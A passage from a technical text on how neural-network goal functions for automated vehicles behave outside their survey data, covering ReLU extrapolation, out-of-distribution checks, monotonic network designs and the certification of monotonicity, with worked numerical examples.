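Saturating networks use units such as tanh, which flatten out at both ends. *Periodic Extrapolative Generalisation in Neural Networks* (Belcak and Wattenhofer, 2022) cites earlier findings that, outside their data, ReLU networks tend towards plus or minus infinity while tanh networks approach a constant. The saturating network in the table is −10·tanh(x/10), which stays within 0.4 of the linear formula on all six surveyed cases. It scores 30 victims only 0.3 lower than 20, so a small penalty on another attribute could outweigh ten more victims.

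### A network that rates 20 victims above none

The ReLU network in the table is

f(x) = −x + 1.5·max(0, x − 4.8)

The model scores 0 to 5 victims at 0, −1, −2, −3, −4 and −4.7, so the score falls at every step in the data. But beyond 4.8 the slope is −1 + 1.5 = +0.5, so six victims score −4.2, which is better than the −4.7 for five. From 15 victims upwards the score is positive, and the machine ranks harming all of them above harming nobody.

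The data can't rule this network out because other networks give the same six scores. The bend can lie anywhere from 4 to just below 5, as long as the change in slope multiplied by the distance from the bend to 5 equals 0.3.

| Position of the bend | Change in slope | Slope beyond it | Score for 20 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 0.3 | −0.7 | −15.2 |
| 4.7 | 1.0 | 0 | −4.7 |
| 4.8 | 1.5 | +0.5 | +2.8 |
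| 4.9 | 3.0 | +2.0 | +25.3 |

These four networks have the same accuracy and likelihood, and all four pass a check of every step between surveyed cases. More participants wouldn't help unless someone asked them about cases with more than five people.

So something other than the data must determine which of these networks training produces. *Exactness at Inference*, a September preprint by Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), lists the possible factors: the architecture, the training algorithm, the scale of the random starting weights and the moment when training stops. A developer who retrains the network from new starting weights may therefore get a different slope. Moving the bend from 4.7 to 4.8 is enough to turn a flat tail into a rising one. Something similar probably happened in the London test that Feng and colleagues sorted by cost, where higher fares raised predicted use for most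 of the expensive trips.

Penalising large weights in training would favour the first network in the table, which has the smallest change in slope. This is often sensible, but it is a general preference for gentle curves and adds no information about what people think of large accidents. Asking a few questions about accidents involving 20 people would add some. Testing one step beyond the edge of the data takes even less effort, and in this example the score for six people already shows the fault.

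### How soon the straight line begins

Any ReLU network has a finite number of straight pieces, so it must become straight eventually. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, asked how soon this happens. They considered outcomes t·v at growing distances t along a fixed direction v from the origin (the point where every input is zero), and proved that for any further distance h,

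f((t + h)·v) − f(t·v) → β·h as t grows

The slope β depends on the direction and the training data. The network's actual slope comes within ε of β once t is of order 1/ε, so halving the gap takes about twice the distance.

The proof covers a two-layer network trained to minimise squared errors. It assumes the "neural tangent kernel regime", in which the network is infinitely wide, starts from random weights on a particular scale, and learns in infinitely small steps. No real network meets these conditions, and choice models usually learn from choices rather than from squared errors in scores.

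The experiments are therefore at least as important as the proof. Xu and colleagues trained networks with various depths, widths and training settings, and fitted straight lines to their predictions outside the training range. R², which is 1 for a perfect fit, was always above 0.99. The predictions became straight almost immediately after the data ended. The networks failed to continue quadratic, cosine and square-root functions, but did well on linear ones.

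The theorem guarantees that the tail is straight, but the tail could still slope the wrong way. By a second theorem, under the same assumptions about training, the network converges to the true function as the number of examples grows if that function is linear and the training data fill a connected region that covers every direction from the origin. Counts of victims are never negative, so they don't cover every direction. When Xu and colleagues restricted some inputs to one sign, or held one input constant, the errors outside the data became much larger.

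An analyst can improve coverage by measuring each attribute from the middle of its range, so that 0 to 5 people becomes −2.5 to +2.5. Gaps remain between the survey's separate levels, and missing combinations of attributes can leave whole directions uncovered. Xu and colleagues give the example of photographs in which camels appear only in deserts. In the vehicle survey by Gros and colleagues, severe injuries appear only with moderate distress or severe trauma.

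Fitting a linear formula only requires enough variation in the data to separate the weights, because the analyst has already assumed that the relationship is linear. A network that has to learn this from the data needs a more varied survey.

Xu and colleagues also found that networks extrapolate better when their designers build the curved part of a task into the structure or the inputs, leaving only a linear part to learn. If a society decides that its concern should grow with the logarithm of the number of victims, x, the developer can give the network log(1 + x) instead of x. But making the right shape available doesn't ensure that training will reach it. Belcak and Wattenhofer gave a network a single wave-shaped unit with an adjustable frequency and trained it on a signal from an identical unit. Only a minority of runs reached the correct frequency, even though they all started close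 to it.

### Confidence far from the data

A straight tail also makes a network more confident as its inputs move further from the training data. Rocha and colleagues describe a result by Hein and colleagues showing that ReLU networks can produce arbitrarily high confidence far from that data. Under the logit formula, the predicted probability approaches 1 as the difference in scores grows without limit.

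The network that bends at 4.8 predicts that 94% of people would rather have 20 victims than none. For 100 victims, the score is +42.8 and the predicted share is 100% to more than 15 decimal places. If a developer had the system hand over to a human whenever the predicted share was close to 50%, it would not hand over in the worst accidents.

Rocha and colleagues also tested whether smoother units avoid the problem. They trained three networks on the function x² between −3 and 3, and all three fitted it almost exactly. Beyond 3, the ReLU network continued at roughly the slope it had at the edge. A network of sigmoid units, which saturate, levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other, although x² keeps growing. The third network used GELU units, which are standard in language models. A single GELU unit is flat on one side and straight on the other, but training produced units facing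 both ways, so the network grew along a nearly straight line on both sides. It returned about 1,100 at x = 200, where the correct value is 40,000.

Rocha and colleagues conclude that a model generalises outside its data only if it computes something with the same structure as the mechanism that generated the data. For example, a ReLU network can continue |x| perfectly because |x| consists of two straight pieces. This standard is useful in physics, where there is a law to recover, but harder to apply to moral judgements, because people's answers about five victims may not follow any rule that also determines their answers about 20. A weighted sum can give 20 victims a score of exactly −20, but that score is right only if people would accept it.

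### Networks that return to an average

Kang and colleagues found more regular behaviour outside the data in networks with high-dimensional inputs such as images. As inputs became less like the training data, predictions tended towards a constant close to the best single guess one could make without seeing the input. The pattern appeared on eight datasets, in two families of architecture and with three kinds of training loss. Rocha and colleagues use this work to limit their own claim.

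Rocha and colleagues reconcile this with the straight tails by pointing to differences in network design. Many large networks contain normalisation layers, which keep internal values within bounds, and a classifier's probabilities can't exceed 1. A small network that takes a few attributes as input and outputs an unbounded score usually has neither restriction. A goal function with six attributes is therefore more likely to continue in a straight line outside its data, while a reward model that takes text as input may behave more like the networks in Kang's experiments.

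A model whose scores return to a predictable constant outside its data can still score a catastrophe badly. Suppose that familiar outcomes range from −8 for several deaths to +2 for a harmless manoeuvre, with an average of −1. If an unprecedented disaster is so unlike these outcomes that its score moves to −1, the machine will choose the disaster over several deaths. Between two unprecedented disasters, both scores move towards the same constant, so the choice depends on tiny differences between them. Rocha and colleagues consider this behaviour more dangerous in one respect than producing absurd scores, because people are less likely to suspect a plausible middling number.

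### The first pedestrian and the twentieth

A formula whose signs are all correct can also give badly wrong results when the numbers are large. The Swedish survey by Habla and colleagues shows how much depends on which numbers respondents saw. In its scenario, a rock falls in front of an automated car. If the car continues, it hits the rock and its passengers die; if it swerves, it kills pedestrians on a crossing. Each group has one to five people, and the questions covered all 25 combinations.

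Habla and colleagues fitted a linear formula with a constant in favour of continuing. For the basic version, in which everyone is an adult and nobody is to blame, the average weights are

U(continue) = 6.21 − 1.87·passengers

U(swerve) = −1.97·pedestrians

The two scores are equal when the number of passengers is 3.33 + 1.05·pedestrians. It takes 4.4 passengers to offset the first pedestrian and about one more to offset each additional pedestrian. The first figure falls to 2.4 if the pedestrians are crossing on a red light and rises to 5.9 if they are children.

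A function with one weight per life and no constant can't reproduce this. The table compares the fitted formula with two simpler functions that an analyst might take from the same study.

| Pedestrians | Passengers needed, fitted formula | At 1.05 per pedestrian | At 4.4 per pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4 | 1.1 | 4.4 |
| 5 | 8.6 | 5.3 | 21.9 |
| 20 | 24.4 | 21.1 | 87.6 |

At the rate of 1.05, the car would kill one pedestrian to save two passengers, which the average respondent opposes. An analyst who had asked only about single pedestrians might arrive at a rate of 4.4, and the car would then let 87 passengers die to spare 20 pedestrians.

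The fitted formula's result for 20 people is also a guess, as are some of its results for much smaller numbers. The average weights favor swerving in only one of the 25 combinations, five passengers against one pedestrian. They never favor it when children are on the crossing. The figure of 5.9 passengers is an extrapolation, because no car in the survey carried more than five.

Many respondents never revealed a trade-off. In the basic version, 53% always chose to continue, and with children 66% did. Their answers show that five passengers weren't enough to make them swerve, but not whether 20 or 1,000 would be, or whether they believe a car must never steer into a bystander. Habla and colleagues assumed that the constant follows a bell curve across the population and that nobody's weights are positive. These assumptions give practically everyone some finite number of passengers for whom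 they would swerve, including any respondents who would refuse at every number.

### Questions the vehicle survey never asked

The survey by Gros and colleagues has different gaps because its attributes are categorical. The number of victims isn't an attribute, so the death of one person and the deaths of ten similar people get the same score. The age groups leave a gap between 70 and 80, so someone has to decide which neighbouring group a 75-year-old belongs to. Under the critical weights, that choice changes the score by 0.33, which is more than the 0.19 difference between moderate and high environmental damage.

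The largest gap is between minor and severe injuries, because the rule that the car must always avoid the more severe group rests only on the pilot study, which had ten participants. The rule seems reasonable for most cases, but it makes the car drive on the wrong side of the road, destroy nearby infrastructure and leave a child with lasting trauma and a small fracture if the only alternative is a severe injury to an 85-year-old man who ran into the road. Nobody in the main survey judged such a choice.

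The two scoring tables can't replace the rule, because they have no common scale. Suppose a victim is over 80 and fully responsible for the danger, with moderate distress, legal driving and minimal environmental damage. The non-critical weights add up to −1.59 for a minor injury, and the critical weights add up to −0.54 for a severe one. Comparing these totals directly would make the severe injury the better outcome by 1.05.

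In a real car this can happen as soon as outcomes are uncertain. The car needs a single average score for a manoeuvre with a 90% chance of a minor injury and a 10% chance of a severe one, and averaging numbers from the two tables would reward a higher risk of severe injury. Gros and colleagues suggest sorting situations by thresholds on the probability and severity of harm, and warn of grey zones where the car might pick the wrong category. The thresholds determine which table the car uses, but finding out how much additional risk of severe injury is worth accepting to avoid a minor one requires questions that include both.

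### Reading an extrapolation or testing for it

Before anyone relies on a model, errors are easier to find in a parametric formula than in a learned function. Anyone who sees "−1 per victim" can work out the score for 20 victims and object to it. An analyst can list the formula's consequences at 10, 100 and 1,000 victims and present them to the public or a regulator. The same checks work for a curve with a turning point, such as the quadratic that rewards additional injuries.

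An auditor normally has to run tests on a neural network, but ReLU networks without normalisation layers allow a shortcut. The offsets inside the units determine where the bends lie, but they no longer affect the slope far from the data. The auditor can therefore set every offset to zero, enter 1 for one harm and 0 for everything else, and read the output. The output is the network's eventual slope as that harm grows, whatever fixed values the other attributes have. For the network that bends at 4.8, this slope is −1 + 1.5·max(0, 1), or +0.5.

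With six attributes, six such evaluations show whether the score will eventually rise with any single harm. A positive number proves that the network fails, but the check can miss other failures. It doesn't show where the last straight piece begins or whether the score rises somewhere before that. It also doesn't cover several harms growing together, which they can do in infinitely many proportions.

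Predictability doesn't make a formula correct. The level-coded table, though readable, doesn't cover the deaths of ten people. But a reader can see that gap from the list of levels, without having to guess which cases to test.

### Detecting cases outside the data

A machine can also check each case before it uses the score. The simplest check compares every attribute with its range in the survey. This needs very little computation and would flag a case with 20 victims, but it misses unfamiliar combinations of familiar values. Surveys contain very few of the possible combinations. The 12 critical questions in the vehicle survey, for example, describe at most 24 different outcomes out of 1,024. Nearly every critical case that a car meets will therefore be a new combination, and a range check will pass all of those whose attribute levels are listed in the survey.

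A stricter method uses the convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of the surveyed outcomes. A case x lies inside it if there are weights λ₁, λ₂, …, none negative and adding up to 1, such that

x = λ₁·x₁ + λ₂·x₂ + …

where x₁, x₂ and so on are the outcomes in the data. Standard software can look for such weights. The trouble is that the hull covers less and less of the possible range as attributes are added. To cover every combination of values between the lowest and highest levels, the data must include every corner, meaning every combination of extremes. Six attributes have 64 corners, so 24 outcomes can't cover them however well the analyst chooses. Twenty attributes have about a million. For a model that turns text into thousands of numbers, almost every new input will lie outside the hull, and the alarm becomes useless.

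A model can also go wrong inside the hull. If the data contain only accidents with no victims and accidents with five, the hull includes every number in between, but a flexible network could still bend upwards there.

Distance is a more gradual measure. The machine finds the most similar case in the data and raises an alarm if that case is too far away. To measure distance, someone must first decide whether the step from severe injury to death is as large as the step from a clean road to a scratched one. With many attributes, distances also become hard to tell apart, so the nearest case is hardly nearer than any other. For random points in a cube, the standard deviation of the squared distance is about 48% of the average with six attributes, but less than 4% with a thousand.

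A distant case can also have an obvious answer. Rocha and colleagues demonstrated this with a wave pattern on a ring, testing models at larger radii than in the training data. Because the wave repeats, anyone who knew the rule could work out the answer at 56% of the test points from the training data. A distance alarm rejected all of those points, which were on average further from the data than the rest. Similarly, an accident with 20 victims is far from the data of a survey that stops at five, but an otherwise identical outcome with no victims is obviously better. A dominance check can settle that case even when the model's score is worthless.

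The last common method is to train several networks from different starting weights and treat disagreement as a warning. This works well on the example with the movable bend, where scores for 20 victims range from −15.2 to +25.3. Agreement is much weaker evidence, because networks of the same type tend to make the same mistake. On the wave pattern, the average error of six networks was above 4, although the true values stay between −1 and 1, and their disagreement was only about a quarter of that error. On a simpler curve, disagreement was only 9% of the error, since all the networks continued in the same direction. Adding a tree model and a linear formula to the ensemble would at least make its members extrapolate in different ways.

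All four methods compare cases only on the attributes that someone chose to record. When Gros and colleagues asked their participants whether the six attributes fully define such decisions, only 19% said yes. If a lorry beside the crossing is carrying petrol but the attribute list has no entry for fire, the case can match a surveyed one exactly, and none of the methods will flag it.

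## Networks with guaranteed monotonicity

Training penalties leave some cases in which more harm still raises the score. Ruling these out requires a hard constraint. A developer can either build a network in which more harm can't raise the score, whatever its weights, or train an ordinary network and then prove that it has this property.

Research on monotonic networks mostly describes functions that never fall as their inputs rise. A developer can use such a network as a goal function by having it compute how bad an outcome is, B(x), and setting the score to U(x) = −B(x). If B never falls when a harm gets worse, U never rises.

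### Weights that can't be negative

In a network with one layer of units, badness is

B(x) = a₁·σ(w₁·x + b₁) + a₂·σ(w₂·x + b₂) + …

Here σ is the activation, the fixed curve that each unit applies to its weighted sum of the harms. By the chain rule, the slope of B in harm k is the sum over all units of aᵢ·σ′·wᵢₖ, where σ′ is the slope of the activation and wᵢₖ is the weight of unit i on harm k. If no a or w is negative and the activation never falls, no term in this sum is negative, so the slope can't be negative. In a deeper network each term has more factors, but none of them is negative.

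*Conformal Quantile Regression for Neural Probabilistic Constitutive Modeling* (2026) gives a short proof of monotonicity that does not use slopes. Raising a layer's inputs never lowers its outputs, and the same holds for the next layer. The proof requires non-negative weights, so the software trains unrestricted numbers and uses their squares as weights, much like the exponential that fixes a sign in a parametric model. *Data-Driven Compositional Safety Verification of Interconnected Monotone Systems* (2026) relies on the same condition for networks with several inputs.

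Only the attributes with an agreed direction need this treatment. The others can enter the first layer through weights of either sign, or first pass through their own unrestricted network.

However, such a network may be able to represent very few functions. *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto, 2025) explains that with ReLU units and non-negative weights it can only be convex, which means that each additional unit of harm counts at least as much as the one before. If people rated no injuries at 0, one at 1 and two at 1.6, no such network could fit their answers.

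Combinations of harms have a similar problem, because the network cannot let one harm make another count for less. Suppose people give severe trauma alone a badness of 2 and death alone a badness of 10. They also give death with trauma a 10, because they think the trauma no longer matters. The network would have to give the combination at least 12.

For this reason, developers long preferred activations that level off at both ends, such as the sigmoid and tanh. Sartor and colleagues cite a 2022 proof that four layers of step functions are enough to approximate any monotone function. A steep sigmoid resembles a step function. But these networks train slowly when many units are on the flat parts of their curves. Their output also has an upper limit, so the badness they compute must eventually level off.

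Sartor and colleagues proved that ReLU units can do the job in four layers as well, as long as the layers alternate between the ReLU, which is flat on the left, and its mirror image, which is flat on the right. Making every weight negative or zero has the same effect in a network with an even number of layers, because the sign reversals cancel in pairs. For example,

B(x) = 4.8 − max(0, 4.8 − x)

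has a weight of −1 before the unit and another after it. Badness rises by 1 per victim up to 4.8 and then stays there. This function is monotone, and a ReLU network with non-negative weights can't represent it.

Their final design needs no sign constraint at all. Each layer splits its weights into a positive part W⁺ and a negative part W⁻ and computes

W⁺·σ(x) + W⁻·σ(−x) + b

Since σ(−x) falls as x rises, multiplying it by a negative weight gives a term that rises with x. Training can then use ordinary weights and starting values.

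### Minimums, tables, integrals and slope limits

Joseph Sill's min-max network (1998) computes weighted sums with non-negative weights, sorts them into fixed groups, takes the highest value in each group and outputs the lowest of these. Both operations preserve monotonicity. The maximum lets the curve bend upwards and the minimum lets it bend downwards, so together they can follow any monotone curve. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) proves this on a bounded range for a variant that passes each maximum through another monotone network before taking the minimum. The original is hard to train because only one weighted sum determines the output for any given input, and training adjusts only that one. Igel's smooth version (2024) avoids this by blending the sums.

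*Global Optimization Networks* (Zhao, Louidor and colleagues, 2022) describes a lattice function as a look-up table with interpolation between the entries. For six attributes with four levels each, the table has 4,096 entries, one per outcome. It is monotone if no entry is lower than the entry for a less harmful neighbour. This gives 18,432 inequalities, covering the same pairs that an auditor of a parametric model would compare. Training adjusts the entries without ever breaking these inequalities. With more attributes the table becomes too large, so developers add up many small tables that each cover a few attributes. Giving injury priority over property damage only requires further inequalities. From every starting point, the entry for one more level of injury must be at least as high as the entry for one more level of property damage.

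Wehenkel and Louppe proposed in 2019 that the network compute the slope of the function instead of its value, a method that *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (2026) lists among the main current approaches. For a single harm,

B(x) = B(0) + ∫₀ˣ g(t) dt

where g is a network whose output is always positive, for example because its last step is an exponential. Adding up positive slopes gives a rising function. A positive slope in one harm says nothing about the slope in another, so a function of several harms needs an integral for each. The computer also approximates each integral from a limited number of points, and the guarantee holds only up to that error.

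Another design starts from a network g whose slope in each harm always stays between −λ and λ. Developers can ensure this by limiting the size of the weights, although Sartor and colleagues note that the best-known version depends on very specific activations. Adding a linear term gives

B(x) = g(x) + λ·(x₁ + x₂ + …)

The slope of B in each harm then lies between 0 and 2λ.

All these designs are monotone within the range of a survey, but they behave differently as the number of victims grows beyond it.

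| Design | Badness beyond the survey |
|---|---|
| Non-negative weights with ReLU | rises at least as fast as at the edge |
| Non-negative weights with sigmoid | levels off |
| Min-max, or ReLU with alternating directions | follows a straight line, which may be flat |
| Lattice | has no value unless the software treats 20 victims as 5 |
| Integral of a positive network | rises, but perhaps by next to nothing |
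| Limited slopes plus a linear term | rises by between 0 and 2λ per victim |

### Flexibility and accuracy in 2026

The newest of these designs puts a separate adjustable curve on every connection of the network, so a reader can plot how each input affects each unit. *Monotonic Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (Krasnov, Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) makes these curves monotone by setting each coefficient to the previous one plus an exponential. The same method can be used for the levels of a traffic offence.

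They tested it on artificial functions known to be monotone, which is the most favourable setting for a monotonicity constraint. With six inputs, the median error was 0.05 for their network, 0.02 for Igel's smooth min-max network and about 16,000 for the same type of network without the constraint.

The designs are hard to tell apart by their accuracy on real data. A common test is COMPAS, a dataset on 6,172 people arrested in Florida, used to predict who will commit another crime within two years. Krasnov and colleagues report an accuracy of 69.6% for their network and 69.5% for the smooth min-max network. Sartor and colleagues report 69.5% for theirs, 69.3% for plain non-negative weights with sigmoid units, and about 68% for older lattice and min-max networks. But Liu, Han and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks*, measured only 67.3% for a network with non-negative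 weights. These two versions of the simplest design, non-negative weights, differ by two points, which is as much as most of the designs differ from each other.

These comparisons of real-world accuracy include only methods that can enforce monotonicity. They therefore help a developer choose among such methods, but they don't show how much the constraint reduces accuracy.

Krasnov and colleagues also prove a limit on how many extra features a monotone network needs. Suppose a network summarises each case in N features, k of which are not monotone, and similar cases form compact clusters. Then N + k monotone features, at most twice the original number, are enough to separate the same clusters. They split each non-monotone feature into a rising part and a falling part, and store the falling part with its sign reversed. To recover the original feature, a later step has to subtract one part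 from the other, which a goal function that must be monotone from start to finish can't do. The theorem is useful for sorting cases into groups, but it doesn't allow a monotone goal function to represent a preference that isn't monotone.

### Proving that a trained network is monotone

Liu and colleagues train an ordinary ReLU network without restricting its form. They penalize negative slopes of B, checking the slopes at 1,024 random points of the permitted input range in each training step. After training, a solver searches the whole range for the lowest slope. If that slope is negative, they multiply the penalty's weight by ten and train again, repeating this until the solver finds no negative slope.

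The search is possible because a ReLU unit is either off, with a slope of zero, or on. With zᵢ = 1 for a unit that is on and zᵢ = 0 for one that is off, the slope in harm k is

a₁·w₁ₖ·z₁ + a₂·w₂ₖ·z₂ + …

The solver minimises this sum over combinations of zeros and ones. Extra conditions link each z to the outcome x, so the solver can't combine units that no single outcome would switch on together. This is a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear conditions in which some unknowns must be whole numbers.

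The network that rated 20 victims as better than none has a badness of x − 1.5·max(0, x − 4.8), where x is the number of victims. Its slope is 1 − 1.5z, where z is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off. From 0 to 4 victims, the unit is always off, so the slope is 1 and the network passes. From 0 to 5, the solver finds a slope of −0.5 at x = 4.9, where the unit is on. An earlier check of every step between whole numbers of victims up to five missed this.

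Plots can miss violations too. Liu and colleagues show a network trained on COMPAS that looks monotone when one varies each of four attributes separately, starting from one person's record. Changing several attributes at once gives another record that is no worse on any of them but gets a higher risk score. Moving from the first record to the second by changing one attribute at a time must therefore raise the score at some step, but that step doesn't start from the record in the plots.

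With 100 units in the first layer, the search took less than four seconds on a 48-core computer. But the number of on/off patterns doubles with each additional unit, and Liu and colleagues consider an exact search impractical at around 1,000 units. The solver can stop early and report a lower bound on the true minimum. If that bound is zero or higher, the proof is complete.

Depth makes monotonicity harder to prove than width does, because the slope of a deep network depends on products of the zeros and ones in different layers. Three layers of 20 units have 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 such products by Liu and colleagues' formula, although they write "more than 800". They report that solvers fail on a network of this size within a time limit such as an hour. They therefore divide the network into blocks of two layers, train every block to be monotone, and prove each one separately. This excludes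 some networks that are monotone as a whole but contain blocks that are not.

Certification allows networks that a sign constraint would exclude. In one certified network, the product of the weights was negative along 42,972 of the 100,000 paths from a constrained input to the output. Wherever these negative paths were active, other paths outweighed them.

Liu and colleagues found that the penalty tended to leave the lowest slope just below zero, so they added a small margin b. But the formula as printed, the square of max(b, −slope), has the opposite effect when b is positive, because its value does not change for slopes between −b and 0. The square of max(0, b − slope) would create the margin they describe.

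Xu, Vaughan and colleagues (2021), in *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks*, instead search one region at a time. Each on/off pattern that can occur corresponds to a region of the input space where the network is a linear formula. Their algorithm starts in one region and checks the sign of the relevant coefficient. It then switches each unit in turn and uses a linear program to test whether the new region exists. It repeats this for each neighbour it finds until it has visited every region in the chosen range. In a demonstration with two inputs, the network broke the rule in one of the five regions that the range touched.

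This shows an auditor where the failures occur instead of giving only the worst slope. For a goal function, it might show that the fault affects only accidents with more than five victims, or only those that harm children. However, the algorithm has to visit every region. One of their networks, with 20 units and two inputs, divided a small square into 91 regions. A network with 100 units in one layer and six attributes could have almost 1.3 billion. The algorithm skips units that never switch within the chosen range, so it works best for a small neighbourhood of cases.

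### The range that a proof covers

A proof of monotonicity covers only the declared input range. Suppose training had put the bend at 5.2 victims instead of 4.8, so that badness is x − 1.5·max(0, x − 5.2). On the range from 0 to 5, the unit always outputs zero, so the network passes. At 20 victims its badness is −2.2, so the machine would rank harming 20 people above harming nobody.

The developer should therefore declare the range of cases that the machine might meet, not the range in the survey. If the limit is 1,000 victims, the penalty has to work over that whole range. At run time the machine must check that each case lies within the limits, because the certificate does not cover cases outside them.

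The monotonicity guarantee for networks with non-negative weights, min-max networks and networks with limited slopes follows from the formula, so it holds for every input. Lattices and spline curves are also monotone by construction, but only over a bounded input range. A lattice is defined only up to its outermost entries, and Krasnov and colleagues define their networks for inputs scaled to lie between −1 and 1.

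A network that reads both options together needs the guarantee for the difference between their scores.

### The ethical argument and its cost in accuracy

Wang and Gupta (2020) argue in *Deontological Ethics By Monotonicity Shape Constraints* that monotonicity can express moral duties. Principles such as "favor the less fortunate" concern how a decision should respond to one feature with all else equal, and a monotonicity constraint fixes the direction of that response. They call the approach deontological because the rule protects each individual, regardless of the average result.

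Most fairness measures in machine learning compare averages between groups. Wang and Gupta prove that a model can satisfy such a measure and still violate monotonicity by any amount. Conversely, a monotone goal function may on average score accidents with severe injuries higher than accidents with minor ones, if the severe injuries happen to come with less harm of other kinds. This isn't a fault, since the function still ranks the minor injury higher when all else is equal.

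They tested the constraints on three public datasets. Every row of the table gives accuracy except the last, which gives the AUC, a measure of how well a model ranks successful cases above unsuccessful ones (0.5 is chance). All figures are for new data.

| Task | Constrained features | Without constraints | With constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing the bar exam (27,234 law students) | grades, admission test score | 94.89% | 94.97% |
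| Credit card default (30,000 people) | repayment status in six months | 82.02% | 80.86% |
| Success of school funding requests (619,327 projects) | poverty of the school, number of students | 0.746 | 0.746 |

Without constraints, the models broke the rules even on simple tasks. For students with an admission test score of 15, a neural network with only two inputs rated a grade average of 2.7 above one of 3.5. A credit model treated people five or six months behind on their payments as safer than people two or three months behind. Only 122 people in its training data were three or more months behind. Moral surveys have the same weakness if they contain few cases with the worst harms.

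The constraints caused no measurable loss in two of the tasks, but in the third, test accuracy was 1.16 percentage points lower with them. Wang and Gupta attribute that loss to chance, because accuracy on the training data hardly changed. Chance is possible, but it doesn't easily explain a difference of roughly 70 people in a test set of about 6,000. The difference would be about 1.6 standard errors if the two models had been tested on separate samples of that size. Because they were tested on the same people, it should vary less, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

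The constrained models were also simple, each adding up one curve per feature without interactions, so the table doesn't show how much accuracy a deep network would lose under a constraint. People also broadly agree on the directions in tasks like these. If a constraint contradicts what participants believe, the loss in accuracy could be much larger.

Wang and Gupta note that developers have to identify and constrain every relevant feature, and that the method doesn't directly apply to inputs without an order, such as photographs or voices. The second limit excludes reward models that read text. A developer could train a classifier to rate the levels of harm described in a text and pass these to a monotone network, but if the classifier mistakes a severe injury for a minor one, the guarantee doesn't correct the error.

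### A monotone network that ignores fifteen victims

The function with the two negative weights, B(x) = 4.8 − max(0, 4.8 − x), is the same as min(x, 4.8). As a goal function it reads

f(x) = −min(x, 4.8)

It scores accidents with 0 to 5 victims at 0, −1, −2, −3, −4 and −4.8, close to what the imagined survey implied. It passes the monotonicity check for every number of victims. But it also scores 20 victims at −4.8. If avoiding a scratch on the road adds 0.01 to the score, the machine will harm 20 people instead of 5 to avoid the scratch.

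Requiring the score to fall strictly with the number of victims would change little. With a slope of −0.001 beyond the bend, 15 more victims lower the score by only 0.015, and a slightly deeper scratch lowers it by more.

A constraint can even make this failure more likely. Where noisy answers would make the score rise, a monotone network tends to keep it flat, much as the constrained TasteNet did not respond to cost for many travellers.

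Monotonicity fixes the direction of an effect but not its size, so a developer who wants the fifteen victims to count must add another constraint. The table shows how much three such constraints restrict the score for 20 victims.

| Constraint | Score for 20 victims |
|---|---|
| Monotonicity alone | −4.8 or lower |
| Priority over a damage level worth 0.3 | −9.3 or lower |
| Minimum slope of 0.5 per victim | −12.3 or lower |
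| Convex badness, with a slope of 1 up to 5 victims | −20 or lower |

A developer can easily build in a minimum slope, for example by subtracting 0.5·x from the score of any monotone network, so that each additional victim lowers the total by at least 0.5. Someone has to choose that number, and its effect depends on how much the other attributes can change the score. If they can change it by up to 3 in total, they can still offset as many as six additional victims. The minimum would have to exceed 3 to prevent them from offsetting even one.

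Requiring convexity means assuming that each additional victim counts at least as much as the one before, so there is no new number to choose. ReLU networks with non-negative weights are automatically convex, which is their main weakness in general but useful here. If participants care less about the fifth victim than about the first, however, a convex network will misrepresent their answers even for cases within the survey.

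Attribute priority sets a minimum effect for one attribute by comparing it with another. If one more victim must always count at least as much as one more level of property damage, and each level of damage lowers the score by 0.3, then 15 more victims lower it by at least 4.5. The requirement has to apply at every number of victims, and it guarantees very little if the effect of damage is close to zero. It also assumes that people accept the comparison in these units.

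All three constraints allow a score of −10,000 for 20 victims. With that score, the car would accept almost any other harm to avoid a tiny risk of such an accident. An upper limit on the slope, as in the design with the linear term, would prevent this. But this limit is another number that the survey can't provide if it stops at five victims.

### Who decides which attributes are monotone

For every method in this section, people have to list the attributes and their directions. In the standard tests, the directions are mostly factual expectations. Liu and colleagues require the predicted risk of a new crime to rise with the number of earlier convictions, the risk of default not to rise with income, and the risk of chest disease not to fall with age. Data can support or refute such expectations, but the directions in a goal function are moral judgements, and a survey can only measure how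 many people share them.

The direction of monotonicity is easy to choose for physical harm, since nearly everyone agrees that a death is worse than a severe injury to the same person. Age is much harder. Someone who believes in fair innings would make harm count for more the younger the victim is. Others think that age should never count, or that the death of a parent with small children is worst. Wang and Gupta's examples show that the right direction also depends on the decision. Many societies expect a court not to punish a juvenile more heavily than an adult for the same crime, and an employer's model shouldn't mark down applicants for long experience because its training data contain age discrimination.

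The first view about age requires a monotonicity constraint, and the second requires removing age from the inputs. The third fits a single-peaked constraint, under which badness rises up to some age and then falls. Zhao and colleagues show how to build such functions for one attribute or several. With several attributes, the function never rises as one moves away from the peak in any direction.

These choices would change how a car acts on the survey by Gros and colleagues. In their critical table, the penalty for harming an adult between 20 and 49 is higher than the penalty for harming a child. A single-peaked constraint would keep that order, while a monotonicity constraint would make the two penalties about equal, so the car's choice between the child and the adult would depend on the other attributes.

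A network's output may still depend on age after age is removed from its inputs. Wang and Gupta warn that harmless-looking information can be closely related to sensitive information. A victim's height or walking speed, for example, reveals a good deal about age. A developer who wants age not to matter also has to look for such substitutes.

People may agree on only part of the order for responsibility. Most would probably accept that harm to someone who was careful is at least as bad as harm to someone who ran into the road without looking. It is less clear whether harm to a person who was pushed is worse than harm to a person on a crosswalk. The developer can leave this open by giving the network separate yes/no inputs for "less than fully responsible" and "not responsible at all", both with non-negative weights, and a third input for "pushed" with a weight of either sign, so that the constraint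 covers only the steps people agree on.

People who agree on the direction of an attribute's effect can still disagree about its size, because monotonicity permits an effect of zero but doesn't require it. Those who think that blame should never influence whom a car hits could accept the constraint and still object to the trained network if it learned a large effect of blame from the survey answers. To satisfy them, the developer would have to remove the attribute.

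Before anyone makes such a decision, the developer can train the network under each competing constraint and list the cases in which the car would act differently. The choice matters little if the versions disagree only about a few rare combinations, but if they disagree about whether to spare a child or an adult, the public should see those cases before the car goes on the road.

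## Combining a parametric core with a learned part

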